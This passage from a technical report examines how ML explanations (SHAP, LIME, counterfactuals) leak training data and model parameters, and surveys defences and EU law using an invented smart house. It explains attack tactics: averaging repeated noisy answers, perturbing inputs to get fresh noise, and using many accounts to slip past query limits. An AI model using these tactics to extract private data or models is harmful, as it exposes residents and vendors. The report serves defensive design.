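The allowance δ is usually tiny, such as one in 100,000. If we ignore δ, a given result can be at most 1.1 times as likely with a patient's record as without it when ε is 0.1, 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and nearly 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8.

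By the same inequality, a membership inference attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. When ε is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 0.27% of members. When ε is 8, the limit at the same false-positive rate is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the attack, although real attacks may still fail.

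At each training step, the usual method, DP-SGD, calculates separately how each record would adjust the model's parameters. It then shrinks any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size, averages the results and adds random noise. Because the size limit caps each record's contribution, the noise can hide it.

An explanation computed only from a private model and the submitted record keeps the model's privacy guarantee. In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) apply the general rule that further processing of a private result can't weaken its protection unless it goes back to the protected data. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the whole model, so releasing more explanations doesn't weaken it. As with NICE in the brain-data experiment, the guarantee no longer holds if the explainer uses the training records again, for example as reference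 data for SHAP.

Privacy reduces accuracy. Patel and colleagues trained networks to classify film reviews and facial expressions, with these results on new data:

| ε | Film reviews | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |
| 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 51% |

The explanations also got worse. At ε = 0.5, the important pixels were scattered randomly over a face. With weaker protection, the area around the lips began to stand out. Oksuz and colleagues add that private training can move the decision boundary, making counterfactuals less practical to act on.

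For connected devices, the strength of the privacy guarantee depends on whether "one record" means a single reading or a whole household. If a home contributes 1,000 hourly readings and each has a guarantee of ε = 0.01, the guarantee for the whole home weakens to ε = 10. To hide whether a household took part, a manufacturer has to define the guarantee over training sets that differ by a whole household, which requires more noise.

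### What private training leaves exposed

Private training doesn't protect live readings. The attacker in the ventilation example could still work out a stranger's room temperature, because they measure the controller's weight using their own ventilation unit.

*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested differentially private training at several values of ε, and none improved protection against attribute inference. Training on synthetic records didn't prevent the attack either. Allana and colleagues also report that differential privacy doesn't stop attribute inference when attributes are strongly correlated, as carbon dioxide levels and occupancy would be.

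Private training doesn't prevent an attacker from copying the model, because the noise added during training becomes part of what the attacker copies. One gradient from a privately trained linear model still contains all its weights.

### Private local explanations

Patel and colleagues also designed an explainer that protects the records it consults. Like LIME, it fits a linear model around the input, but it uses real reference records instead of artificial variants. To explain one decision, it does the following:

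1. It starts with a provisional list of feature weights.
2. It calculates, from all the reference records, how to adjust the weights to fit the target model better near the input.
3. It adds random noise to that adjustment, applies it, and scales the weights down if they exceed a fixed size.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and returns the weights.

The method limits how much distant records count, so one record among m can change an adjustment by at most 1/m. Large reference sets therefore need little noise. The expected error grows roughly in proportion to

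$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{m\,\varepsilon},$$

where n is the number of features. With 10,000 reference records, this error would be about 150 times as large as with the 1.5 million census records in one of the experiments. The method suits a manufacturer with data from many homes better than a gateway with data from one.

On 1,000 film reviews with ε = 0.1, the private explanations shared on average 3.9 of their five most influential words with LIME's. For faces, the explanations looked meaningful only when ε was above about 0.07 per explanation.

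If the target model was trained without differential privacy, this explainer guarantees almost no privacy for the model's training records. The bound on their privacy loss grows in proportion to mε, which is about 150,000 for the census data with ε = 0.1. Patel and colleagues give an extreme example in which a single training record determines every label the model outputs, so any faithful explanation would reveal whether that record was in the training data.

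### Private counterfactuals

In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) built privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. One network alters a record to change the decision, while another judges whether the altered record looks real. To keep the first network from producing near-copies of private records, the researchers limited each record's influence on it during training and added noise.

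Oksuz and colleagues tested private counterfactuals as a defence against an attacker who knew nothing about typical data and submitted 1,000 random records. The attacker trained a copy of the model on the returned counterfactuals to match the original's output probabilities as well as its labels. They reported that private counterfactuals reduced the copy's agreement with the original towards the level reached without counterfactuals, but were also less useful as explanations.

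The formal guarantee applies to the records that the generator learned from, not to copying the classifier. Copies are weaker as a side effect of less informative counterfactuals. The guarantee may not fully cover the records either, because the generator learns from the responses of a classifier that was trained on the same private data without protection. The generator could therefore leak something the classifier had memorised.

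*Differentially Private Counterfactuals via Functional Mechanism* (2022) tested another differentially private design against model copying, membership inference and attribute inference. Both inference attacks used the extracted copy of the model, so a defence that degrades the copy also weakens them. The result may not hold for an attacker who compares counterfactual distances on the service itself.

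### Faithful explanations that hide the boundary

Adding noise to an explanation makes it less accurate, which may be unacceptable if someone has to justify a decision. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) proposes Faithful Defense, which keeps explanations completely faithful but reveals as little as possible about the decision boundary. It works for logical models, such as rule lists and decision trees.

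An explanation can be true but incomplete. Suppose the intrusion detector in the invented house raises an alarm whenever a camera contacts more than 40 destinations a minute. If a camera contacted 60, the service could state that any camera contacting more than 50 raises an alarm. This is true of every such camera but hides the cut-off of 40. If the camera had also broken a second rule, the service could cite whichever of the two rules it had already disclosed.

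Zhong and colleagues treat choosing explanations as a maximum set cover problem, where the goal is to pick a few sets that together cover the most items. The sets can be thought of as rules and the items as the inputs they explain. Each added rule usually covers fewer new inputs than the one before. For problems with this property, repeatedly picking the rule that covers the most new inputs guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

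Even a minimal explanation helps an attacker, because a faithful rule correctly describes how the model treats a whole region of inputs. The method doesn't hide the model's decisions, so an intruder could still find the cut-off by testing 45 destinations and then 42. It also doesn't protect training records or live readings.

### Noise on attributions

An operator can add noise to each SHAP value or LIME weight before sending it, without changing the model. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, this reduced the accuracy of attribute inference to nearly that of guessing, which private training had failed to do. The study suggests that the noise worked by misleading the attacker's classifier. If so, an attacker who trained on noisy explanations might recover some of the lost accuracy. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a related 2025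 study by Allana and Dara measured attack success, the explanations' faithfulness and the model's accuracy together.

Gul and Homayounvala compared adding noise to a fraud detector's explanations with adding noise inside the model, using a nominal ε of 1.2 for both. Adding noise to the SHAP values left predictions unchanged and kept eight of the ten most important features in the top ten. Adding noise to the output values of the model's decision trees reduced a precision-and-recall score from 0.899 to 0.504, about the level of guessing on their balanced data.

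The comparison is good evidence about the defences' drawbacks but weak evidence about how well they protect against leakage. Before either defence was applied, the membership attack on the shared model was right 51.58% of the time. With 1,200 test records, chance can easily produce a difference of 1.58 points from 50%, so there was no clear leak to remove. With noise added to the SHAP values, the attack was right 49.75% of the time.

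The stated ε may also be too low. Gul and Homayounvala limited the Euclidean length of each vector of 40 SHAP values to 0.8 and appear to have scaled the noise to that limit. The type of noise they used must instead be scaled to the largest possible total change across all 40 values, which is about 10. On that basis, ε for one report is closer to 15.

Noise strong enough to cover that whole range would also protect the live reading, because any given report would be almost equally likely whatever the reading was. With ε at 0.1, a report would be at most about 1.1 times as likely for an occupied house as for an empty one. But the resident would then learn almost nothing from the report. A formal guarantee for the explained reading therefore conflicts directly with explaining it, and Oksuz and colleagues list suitable definitions as an open problem.

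Some perturbations barely affect an attack. In Yan and colleagues' data-free copying experiments, an FGSM-style change to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and 0.65 points on CIFAR-10. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an explanation can look different to a person and still contain the structure an attacker needs.

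XRand, a 2023 method, adds noise to each explanation before release to hide which features matter most. This might suit an intrusion detector, whose operator wants to keep those features secret. But Oksuz and colleagues note that XRand's published tests concern backdoors, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a hidden trigger later controls the model. Nobody has shown that XRand prevents model copying, membership inference or inversion.

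### DeepLeak: settings, clipping, masking and noise

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of defences for explanations. They measured membership leakage from 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), then tried to reduce the leakage without retraining the models.

The attacker saw only explanations, without labels or scores. Leakage was the share of training examples the attacker identified when it was allowed to misidentify 0.1% of other examples as training data, so random guessing would find 0.1%. The models were heavily overfitted, and the CIFAR-100 model classified all its training images correctly but only 45% of new ones.

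Two kinds of change reduced leakage. Ten of the methods have adjustable settings, such as the number of segments into which LIME and SHAP divide an image. For these, a search tried 20 combinations and looked for low leakage and stable explanations. The other five are gradient-based methods without such settings, and their attributions went through three steps:

| Step | Destinations | Connection rate | Packet size | Time of day |
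|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Clip to at most 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Mask values below 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Add noise | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Clipping removes unusually large values that might identify a training record, and masking removes small but consistent traces. As printed, the masking step would also delete strong negative values, such as −25 for an empty house (an invented value), though the software may compare absolute values.

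The next table shows some of the results. Ben Hmida and colleagues also tried DP-SGD, with ε between 8 and 10, which reduced the models' accuracy by 2.5% to 10%. The Anchors method returns the parts of an input that are enough to determine the prediction.

| Method and images | Default | After DeepLeak | With DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, CIFAR-10 | 5.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SHAP, traffic signs | 28.83% | 0.29% | 8.23% |
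| LIME, traffic signs | 21.52% | 0.13% | 18.47% |
| Integrated Gradients, traffic signs | 43.52% | 15.88% | 0.39% |
| Saliency map, CIFAR-10 | 5.24% | 0.06% | 0.32% |
| Anchors, CIFAR-10 | 45.44% | 14.16% | 41.79% |

The abstract's claim that default settings leak up to 74.9% more than earlier work had reported is hard to match with the study's tables. For Integrated Gradients on traffic signs, the new attack found 43.52% of members and the strongest earlier attack found 1.7%, a difference of about 25 times. For SmoothGrad on CIFAR-100, the new attack did worse, at 6.81% against 16.3%.

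The abstract also credits clipping, masking and noise with reducing leakage by 46.5% to 95%. The reductions in the full table range from 54% to 100%, and most come from changed settings.

Ben Hmida and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness, at most 3.3% on average, by sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation after a small change to the input. They counted lower sensitivity as better. Sensitivity rose in eight of 45 cases, by up to 8.4%, and the 3.3% matches the average increase in those eight. But sensitivity doesn't show whether an explanation still lists the important features. An explainer that gave the same explanation for every input would have a sensitivity of zero and be useless. Gul and Homayounvala's count of surviving top features is closer to what an administrator needs to know.

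Ben Hmida and colleagues don't describe a test in which the attacker retrained on the altered explanations. An attack trained on ordinary SHAP maps may fail on altered ones only because they differ from its training data. The search also chose settings partly for their low measured leakage, so the measurements understate how much the chosen settings leak. With only 1,500 non-members in the traffic-sign test, a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one or two images.

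The attack may work partly by recognising unfamiliar kinds of images rather than by detecting membership. The successful version drew its practice non-members from a different distribution than its practice members. An earlier version, which drew both from the same source, found only 0.07% to 0.52% of members. Recognising unfamiliar images would help explain why Anchors still scored 42% to 67% after private training. It would also explain why most scores hardly changed when the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy on new images rose from 45% to 80%.

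Clipping, masking and noise may not all be necessary. In a separate test on two gradient methods, clipping alone left leakage of 1.72% and 0.53%. Masking alone left 0% and 0.06%, and noise alone left 0.13% and 0%. Ben Hmida and colleagues say that their defences have no formal guarantee.

### Why repeated answers defeat independent noise

Noise that changes with every answer protects against one question, but an attacker can ask many times and average the answers. If each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation σ, the average of k answers has an error of

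$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

With σ = 0.5 and 100 answers, the error falls to 0.05. In the ventilation example, the weight was 0.4 per degree, so noise of 0.5 makes a temperature estimate from one answer uncertain by 1.25 °C. After 100 answers, which take one day to collect at 100 explanations a day, the uncertainty is about 0.13 °C.

The operator can instead calculate the noise from a secret key and the submitted record, so that submitting the same record again returns the same noisy answer. The operator has to use the same key for every account, or someone with 100 accounts could still collect 100 different answers for one record.

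An attacker can get around this by changing the input slightly each time. Readings of 20.00, 20.01, 20.02 °C and so on each produce fresh noise, while the true SHAP value hardly changes. One hundred such readings cover one degree, and the average of the returned SHAP values again has an error of about 0.05.

Rounding the temperature to whole degrees before choosing the noise prevents this, but it doesn't protect the model. An attacker can ask about each whole degree from 10 to 30 °C and fit a straight line to the 21 noisy answers. The slope gives the weight of 0.4 with an error of about 0.02. But a stranger's single report remains uncertain by 1.25 °C, so fixed noise can protect a reading even when the model is no longer secret.

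A log of many reports is riskier than a single report. If the noise depends on the whole record, a change in the carbon-dioxide reading creates new noise for the same temperature. Someone with 100 reports from a room that stayed at 18 °C could then average them to reduce the noise.

A cumulative privacy budget formally limits leakage from repeated explanations. Each private explanation that consults the reference records uses up some ε, and the service stops consulting them when the total reaches a limit. Under simple addition, 1,500 explanations with ε = 0.01 each use up 15. A tighter rule gives a total of about 2.2 but allows an additional failure probability of one in a million.

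A device that stays in service for years would soon exhaust such a budget. At 100 explanations a day for five years, a total of ε = 1 would leave about 0.000005 for each explanation if the privacy losses simply add up. Patel and colleagues therefore reuse earlier answers. If a new input is close to one already explained, the service returns the old explanation without using any of the budget. Otherwise, it starts the calculation from a suitable old explanation, which usually reduces the number of steps.

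In a test with 4,500 census questions, only 73 needed the maximum of 300 steps, and the first hundred or so questions used most of the budget. Unusual inputs and overfitted models used more of it. After the budget ran out, the service could still answer by fitting new explanations to the old ones, but with a larger error.

All accounts would have to share the budget, since the answers concern the same records. An attacker could then use it up with unusual questions and leave everyone else with poorer explanations. The budget also covers only the reference records, so it doesn't protect the live reading in a report.

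### Which defences fit small devices

None of these studies measured a defence on a sensor or gateway. The table estimates the extra work from how each method operates.

| Defence | Extra work for each explanation | Likely place to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | None | Any device that can run the model |
| Private local explanation | Up to 300 passes over the reference records | Cloud |
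| Fitting to old private explanations | One small calculation on stored answers | Gateway |
| Private counterfactual generator | One run of a neural network | Gateway |
| Clipping, masking and noise | A few operations per feature | Any device |

The manufacturer does all the work of private training, but the method may not suit the small trees that such devices often run. DP-SGD works with models that learn by gradual adjustment, such as linear models and neural networks. Noisy trees failed in the fraud experiment, but that experiment used 500 trees up to 20 levels deep, where a final branch may contain only a few records. A shallow tree trained on data from many homes would have more records in each branch and could need much less noise.

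Stored private explanations would fit on a gateway. At ordinary precision, 4,500 inputs with 20 features each and their explanations take up about 720 kB, which is too much for a microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory.

DeepLeak's search for good settings took between 1,200 and 100,000 seconds for each method on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. A manufacturer would need to run this search only once per model, and the device would then apply the chosen limits with almost no overhead. Fixed noise needs a secret key, and an intruder who copied the key from an unattended gateway could calculate the noise and subtract it.

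Grouping features could reduce both leakage and computation. In DeepLeak, dividing images into fewer segments made SHAP explanations leak less but also less useful. Combining 20 sensor features into five groups would cut an exact SHAP calculation from more than a million combinations to 32. If temperature and carbon dioxide shared one SHAP value, that value alone wouldn't determine either reading, but an administrator would find it harder to tell which sensor had caused the decision.

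## Who should receive which explanation, and where should it be computed?

Each recipient should get the least detailed explanation that still lets them do their job, and the explainer should run where the sensor readings already are. Moving the computation changes who can observe it, but the delivered explanation reveals the same information wherever it was computed. Access rules therefore matter more than location, and European law limits how strict an operator can make them.

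### Which control closes which path

Oksuz and colleagues match ordinary security controls to the five acquisition paths and conclude that no single control covers all five. The last column applies their reasoning to the invented house.

| Control | Path it can close | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Target-released, for strangers | A landlord who holds the account; a stolen password |
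| Role-based detail | Target-released; also limits what a leaked report contains | A break-in to an account with a more detailed view |
| Query limits and extraction detection | Target-released and attacker-derived, if the attack needs many queries | Attacks that need few queries, or that use many accounts |
| Encryption | Secondary disclosure through interception or stolen storage | Any authorised reader who passes the report on |
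| Retention limits | Secondary disclosure of old reports | Copies already exported to a dashboard |
| Audit logs | Secondary disclosure and privileged access, after the event | An intruder who doesn't mind discovery |
| Privacy testing before release | Released global artifact | Nothing can recall a rule list once it is public |

If the operator turns explanations off, attackers can still derive their own from the predictions unless the operator also makes those predictions less precise. For example, the operator could tell outsiders that the boiler is on without giving its exact level.

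An audit log should record who opened a report and when, without copying the report. Tolay's gateway design, however, puts the explanation in the event log. Storing reports separately would let the operator delete them after 30 days and keep plain event records for longer. If the detector raised three alarms a day, a thief who broke into the report store would get 90 reports, compared with 5,475 if the operator kept them for five years.

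Encryption hides a report's contents but not always its existence. If the gateway sends a report only after an alarm, someone watching the encrypted traffic may be able to tell when the alarm occurred. Sending fixed-size messages at regular intervals would hide the timing but delay some reports.

### Why query limits fail

A query limit stops only attacks that need many queries. The table applies a hypothetical limit of ten explanations per account per day to three of the extraction attacks described earlier.

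| Attack | Requests | With one account | With 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, from a score and its gradient | 1 | First day | First day |
| Forest of 50 trees, from exact counterfactuals | 148 | 15 days | First day |
| Image model, data-free copying with gradients | 2.5 million | 685 years | Almost 7 years |

The limit works against the image attack, but a sensor or cheap gateway is more likely to run one of the other two models. Oksuz and colleagues note that copying a model with a few counterfactuals can look like ordinary use. PRADA, their example of extraction detection, looks for unusual spacing between a customer's queries. If the attacker copying the forest used 100 accounts, each would send only one or two queries, too few to show a pattern.

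Counting requests per device makes extra accounts more expensive. If every account needed a secret key from a €100 thermostat, an attacker would have to spend €10,000 to get 100 accounts. A limit shared by all accounts would be harder to avoid, but an attacker could use it up, as with a shared privacy budget.

Restricting which readings a caller may ask about probably helps more. A resident needs reasons only for decisions the boiler has made, so the service can refuse to explain invented readings. An attacker would then have to wait for a useful reading or produce one by heating the room. A single gradient for a real reading would still reveal a linear model, so the service also has to withhold gradients and exact counterfactuals.

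### What each computing location hides

The table compares five places to run the explainer. In the last two, the readings stay hidden from the operator only if the device encrypts or splits them before sending them.

| Where the explainer runs | Who could see the live readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Anyone who breaks into the device | Only methods that need little memory will fit |
| Gateway | Anyone who controls the gateway | 195 ms per explanation in one deployment |
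| Ordinary cloud | The cloud operator, or an intruder there | Little local work, but readings leave the house |
| Protected hardware in the cloud | Only the code inside the protected area | Under 7% extra for one language model; not measured for explanations |
| Secure multi-party computation | No single server, unless enough of them collude | Messages between servers throughout the calculation |

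The smallest devices have very little memory for an explainer. In the microcontroller profile that Dehghani and colleagues used, the model and system left 184 kB of working memory. Their selection procedure marks some explanation methods as "host-only", meaning a larger computer has to run them.

A gateway can do more, including computing explanations locally. *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (Taguta, Nturambirwe and Nyirenda, 2026) describes a temperature forecaster installed in an experimental apple storage facility in South Africa. A Raspberry Pi 4, a small and cheap computer, ran both the model and SHAP without a cloud service. It computed SHAP values only when it predicted that the temperature would leave the permitted range. Each explanation took about 195 ms, compared with 228 ms for the forecast. Average processor use was 1.89% in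 cycles without an explanation and 2.42% in cycles with one. The Pi and its radio gateway together used about 0.2 kWh a day, mostly to stay switched on.

These are some of the few measurements of explanations on a working IoT system, but the workload was light, at one forecast every five minutes. Taguta and colleagues also measured memory before SHAP ran, so the explainer's own memory use is unknown. Their explainer compares each reading with 100 reference records. If a home gateway used the same design, someone who stole it might get 100 records from other homes.

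An explainer that reruns the model thousands of times would be much slower. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) measured an attack detector on a Siemens industrial gateway at 2.9 milliseconds and 3.5 millijoules per run. If the gateway processed them one at a time, the 5,000 runs that LIME used in one of the membership experiments would take 14.5 seconds and 17.5 joules. On a Raspberry Pi 5, they would take 3 seconds.

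The type of model can matter as much as the hardware. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) timed TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, on a desktop-class computer, using models that detected attacks in CICIoT2023 traffic. One explanation took 140 ms for a random forest, 1.1 ms for a single decision tree and 0.3 ms for XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees. All three models had almost the same detection score on a balanced test. A manufacturer could therefore probably compute explanations on the gateway with XGBoost, but might need the cloud with a random forest.

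Explaining fewer decisions saves work and creates fewer reports to protect. When Tolay explained only alarms, the work fell by about half, but none of the missed attacks got an explanation. A second policy, which also explained traffic that the detector had passed with a slightly raised risk score, covered about 95% of missed attacks but saved only 15% to 23% of the work. This policy also leaks a little information, because an intruder who can see that the gateway explained a flow without raising an alarm learns that the flow looked slightly suspicious.

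Protected hardware hides data from the company that runs the computer. *MammothDP* (2026) describes processors that encrypt a program's memory so even the operating system and the administrator can't read it. Before sending any data, the device can check that the expected program is running. The resident's phone would have to decrypt the finished report, because the operator could read it if a company dashboard decrypted it.

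*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this protection added less than 7% overhead for a language model with 8 billion parameters. The survey also reports that newer server designs gave up some resistance to physical attack for speed. Those designs therefore suit a guarded data centre better than a gateway in an unlocked cupboard.

*Secure multi-party computation* splits each secret between several servers. For a temperature of 18 °C, one server might receive the random number 50 and another −32. Neither number alone reveals the temperature, but they add up to 18. The servers can add two secrets without communicating, because each adds the parts it holds, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. An explanation that runs the model many times needs many multiplications, so the method is probably too slow for routine alerts.

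Computing explanations privately may be more suitable for occasional audits. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that lets several parties explain or check a past prediction without showing one another the model or the data. A cryptographic receipt proves that the audit uses the original model, training data and input. Arc also rejects audits of predictions that the model never made. The reported speed-up of up to 10,000 times compares these consistency checks with older ones. It doesn't measure how long a private explanation takes compared with an ordinary one.

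Lycklama and colleagues promise to keep everything secret except what someone can infer from the audit's result. The same exception applies to protected hardware. The attacker in the ventilation example could still work out the room temperature from the report, no matter how secretly the servers computed the report.

### Why federated training isn't enough

Federated training keeps the raw training data in each home, but the model still responds to tonight's readings. If the manufacturer had trained the ventilation controller this way and obtained the same weights, its SHAP values would reveal just as much.

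Some federated systems also share explanations. In *Federated Learning of Explainable AI(FedXAI) for deep learning-based intrusion detection* (2025), each client of a botnet detector computes SHAP values on its own data, and the server combines them into an explanation of the shared model without seeing any client's records. The combined explanation closely matched one computed with access to those records. This comparison tests the method's accuracy, not how much the combined explanation reveals about the clients' data.

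The combining step usually relies on *secure aggregation*, which reveals only the total of all contributions. But if three households contribute and two of them collude, they can subtract their own numbers from the total to find the third. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) adds further protection by having clients send only their most important groups of features, in rounded and noisy form. The paper warns that the remaining pattern can still show what is common or rare among a group of clients. A server that tracks many rounds could link a change in that pattern to an outside event. For example, night-time movement might become an important feature in the week after a care home joined.

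The evidence that federated training reduces membership leakage is weak. In the fraud experiment by Gul and Homayounvala, the attack on SHAP values clearly beat chance for the centrally trained model but not for the federated one. But the two models also had different settings, so federated training may not explain the gap.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any connected device whose readings relate to an identifiable person, which includes most thermostats, wearables and home cameras. Article 15 gives people access to their personal data. A stored explanation of someone's readings is probably personal data, so a tenant could ask the heating manufacturer for a copy. Under the same article, the copy must not harm the rights of others, such as a lodger recorded by the same motion sensor. Article 5 requires operators to delete personal data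 that they no longer need.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A boiler setting would hardly qualify, but an insurance premium set automatically from a wearable's data probably would.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the company that ran the check had used her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far the result would have changed with different personal data. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, one of the most useful kinds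 for copying a model.

A company can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling therefore allows an operator to withhold weights and thresholds in some cases.

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires their makers to give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the output. Article 86 lets a person ask for the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. Article 15 gives makers a reason to disclose less, because it requires protection against cyberattacks, including "confidentiality attacks" on the model where appropriate.

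Few home devices are high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor workers' performance and those that price life or health insurance, both of which may use wearable sensors. It also includes safety components in the supply of heating, gas, water or electricity, but Article 86 gives no right to an explanation for these components. An ordinary home heating controller and the home intrusion detector aren't on the list. Under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components.

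These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

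The Cyber Resilience Act covers the two example systems more directly. It applies to most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, and to the maker's own cloud services if the product needs them to work. Medical devices and most road vehicles have separate rules. From 11 December 2027, makers of covered products must control access, keep data confidential, collect only the data they need and limit the attack surface. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

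This Act doesn't give residents a right to an explanation, but if a maker offers one, the explanation interface needs protecting as part of the product. Intrusion detection systems are in a class that needs an outside conformity assessment, so a vendor who keeps the detector's rules from the public may still have to show an assessor how it protects those rules.

### A disclosure policy for the house

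The policy below is one way to apply these rules. The retention period and the exact contents are design choices, not legal requirements.

| Reader | Heating controller | Intrusion detector | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | In the app, one sentence without numbers; on the thermostat's screen, whether the sensor detected someone | The affected device, the reason in one sentence and what to do | The resident can't check the motion sensor from outside the house |
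| Analyst | Nothing | The three main features, their measured values and the device's normal range, for 30 days | The analyst can't see how close the alarm was to the cut-off |
| Maintainer | SHAP values for test records, or for a real record if the people in the house agree | SHAP values and cut-offs, inside the vendor's test system | Faults that appear in only one home take longer to diagnose |
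| Outside auditor | Results on inputs of the auditor's choice | The complete rules and a test on real traffic; only summary results leave the vendor's system | Other researchers can't check the audit |

In the app, the resident might read "The heating is on because the room is cold". That sentence is true whether or not anyone is home, so a landlord with the account password can't use it to tell whether the tenant is there. The app also has to hide the exact heating level, because the level alone reveals occupancy. This policy can't protect the tenant's privacy when the room is warm, because the boiler then runs only if someone is home, and the word "on" reveals that.

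The details appear on the thermostat because people who can read its screen are already in the house. This protects the household's privacy, but if a faulty motion sensor made the boiler run at full power in an empty house, nobody could find out remotely and the household would waste gas.

The analyst would see that the hijacked camera contacted 60 destinations in a minute and normally contacts between 3 and 8, which is enough to judge the alarm. The report leaves out the cut-off of 40 because that number would help an intruder more than the analyst. But if a camera contacted 41 destinations, an analyst who didn't know the cut-off couldn't tell that the case was borderline, and might spend as long on it as on an obvious attack.

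The maintainer needs the most detail about individual decisions, so a stolen maintainer password would do the most damage. The vendor can reduce the risk by opening access for one fault at a time, closing it afterwards and recording each session. An installer would also have to try invented readings on the vendor's test system instead of through the ordinary interface.

The auditor needs real traffic as well as explanations, because a dishonest vendor could have built the detector to fool an explainer. The auditor also has to know that the model being tested is the one in customers' homes. Protected hardware could confirm which program is running, and a receipt like Arc's could link the test to an earlier prediction. If the auditor then reported that the detector missed 3% of attacks, outsiders could not repeat the test or check the rules for mistakes the auditor had overlooked.
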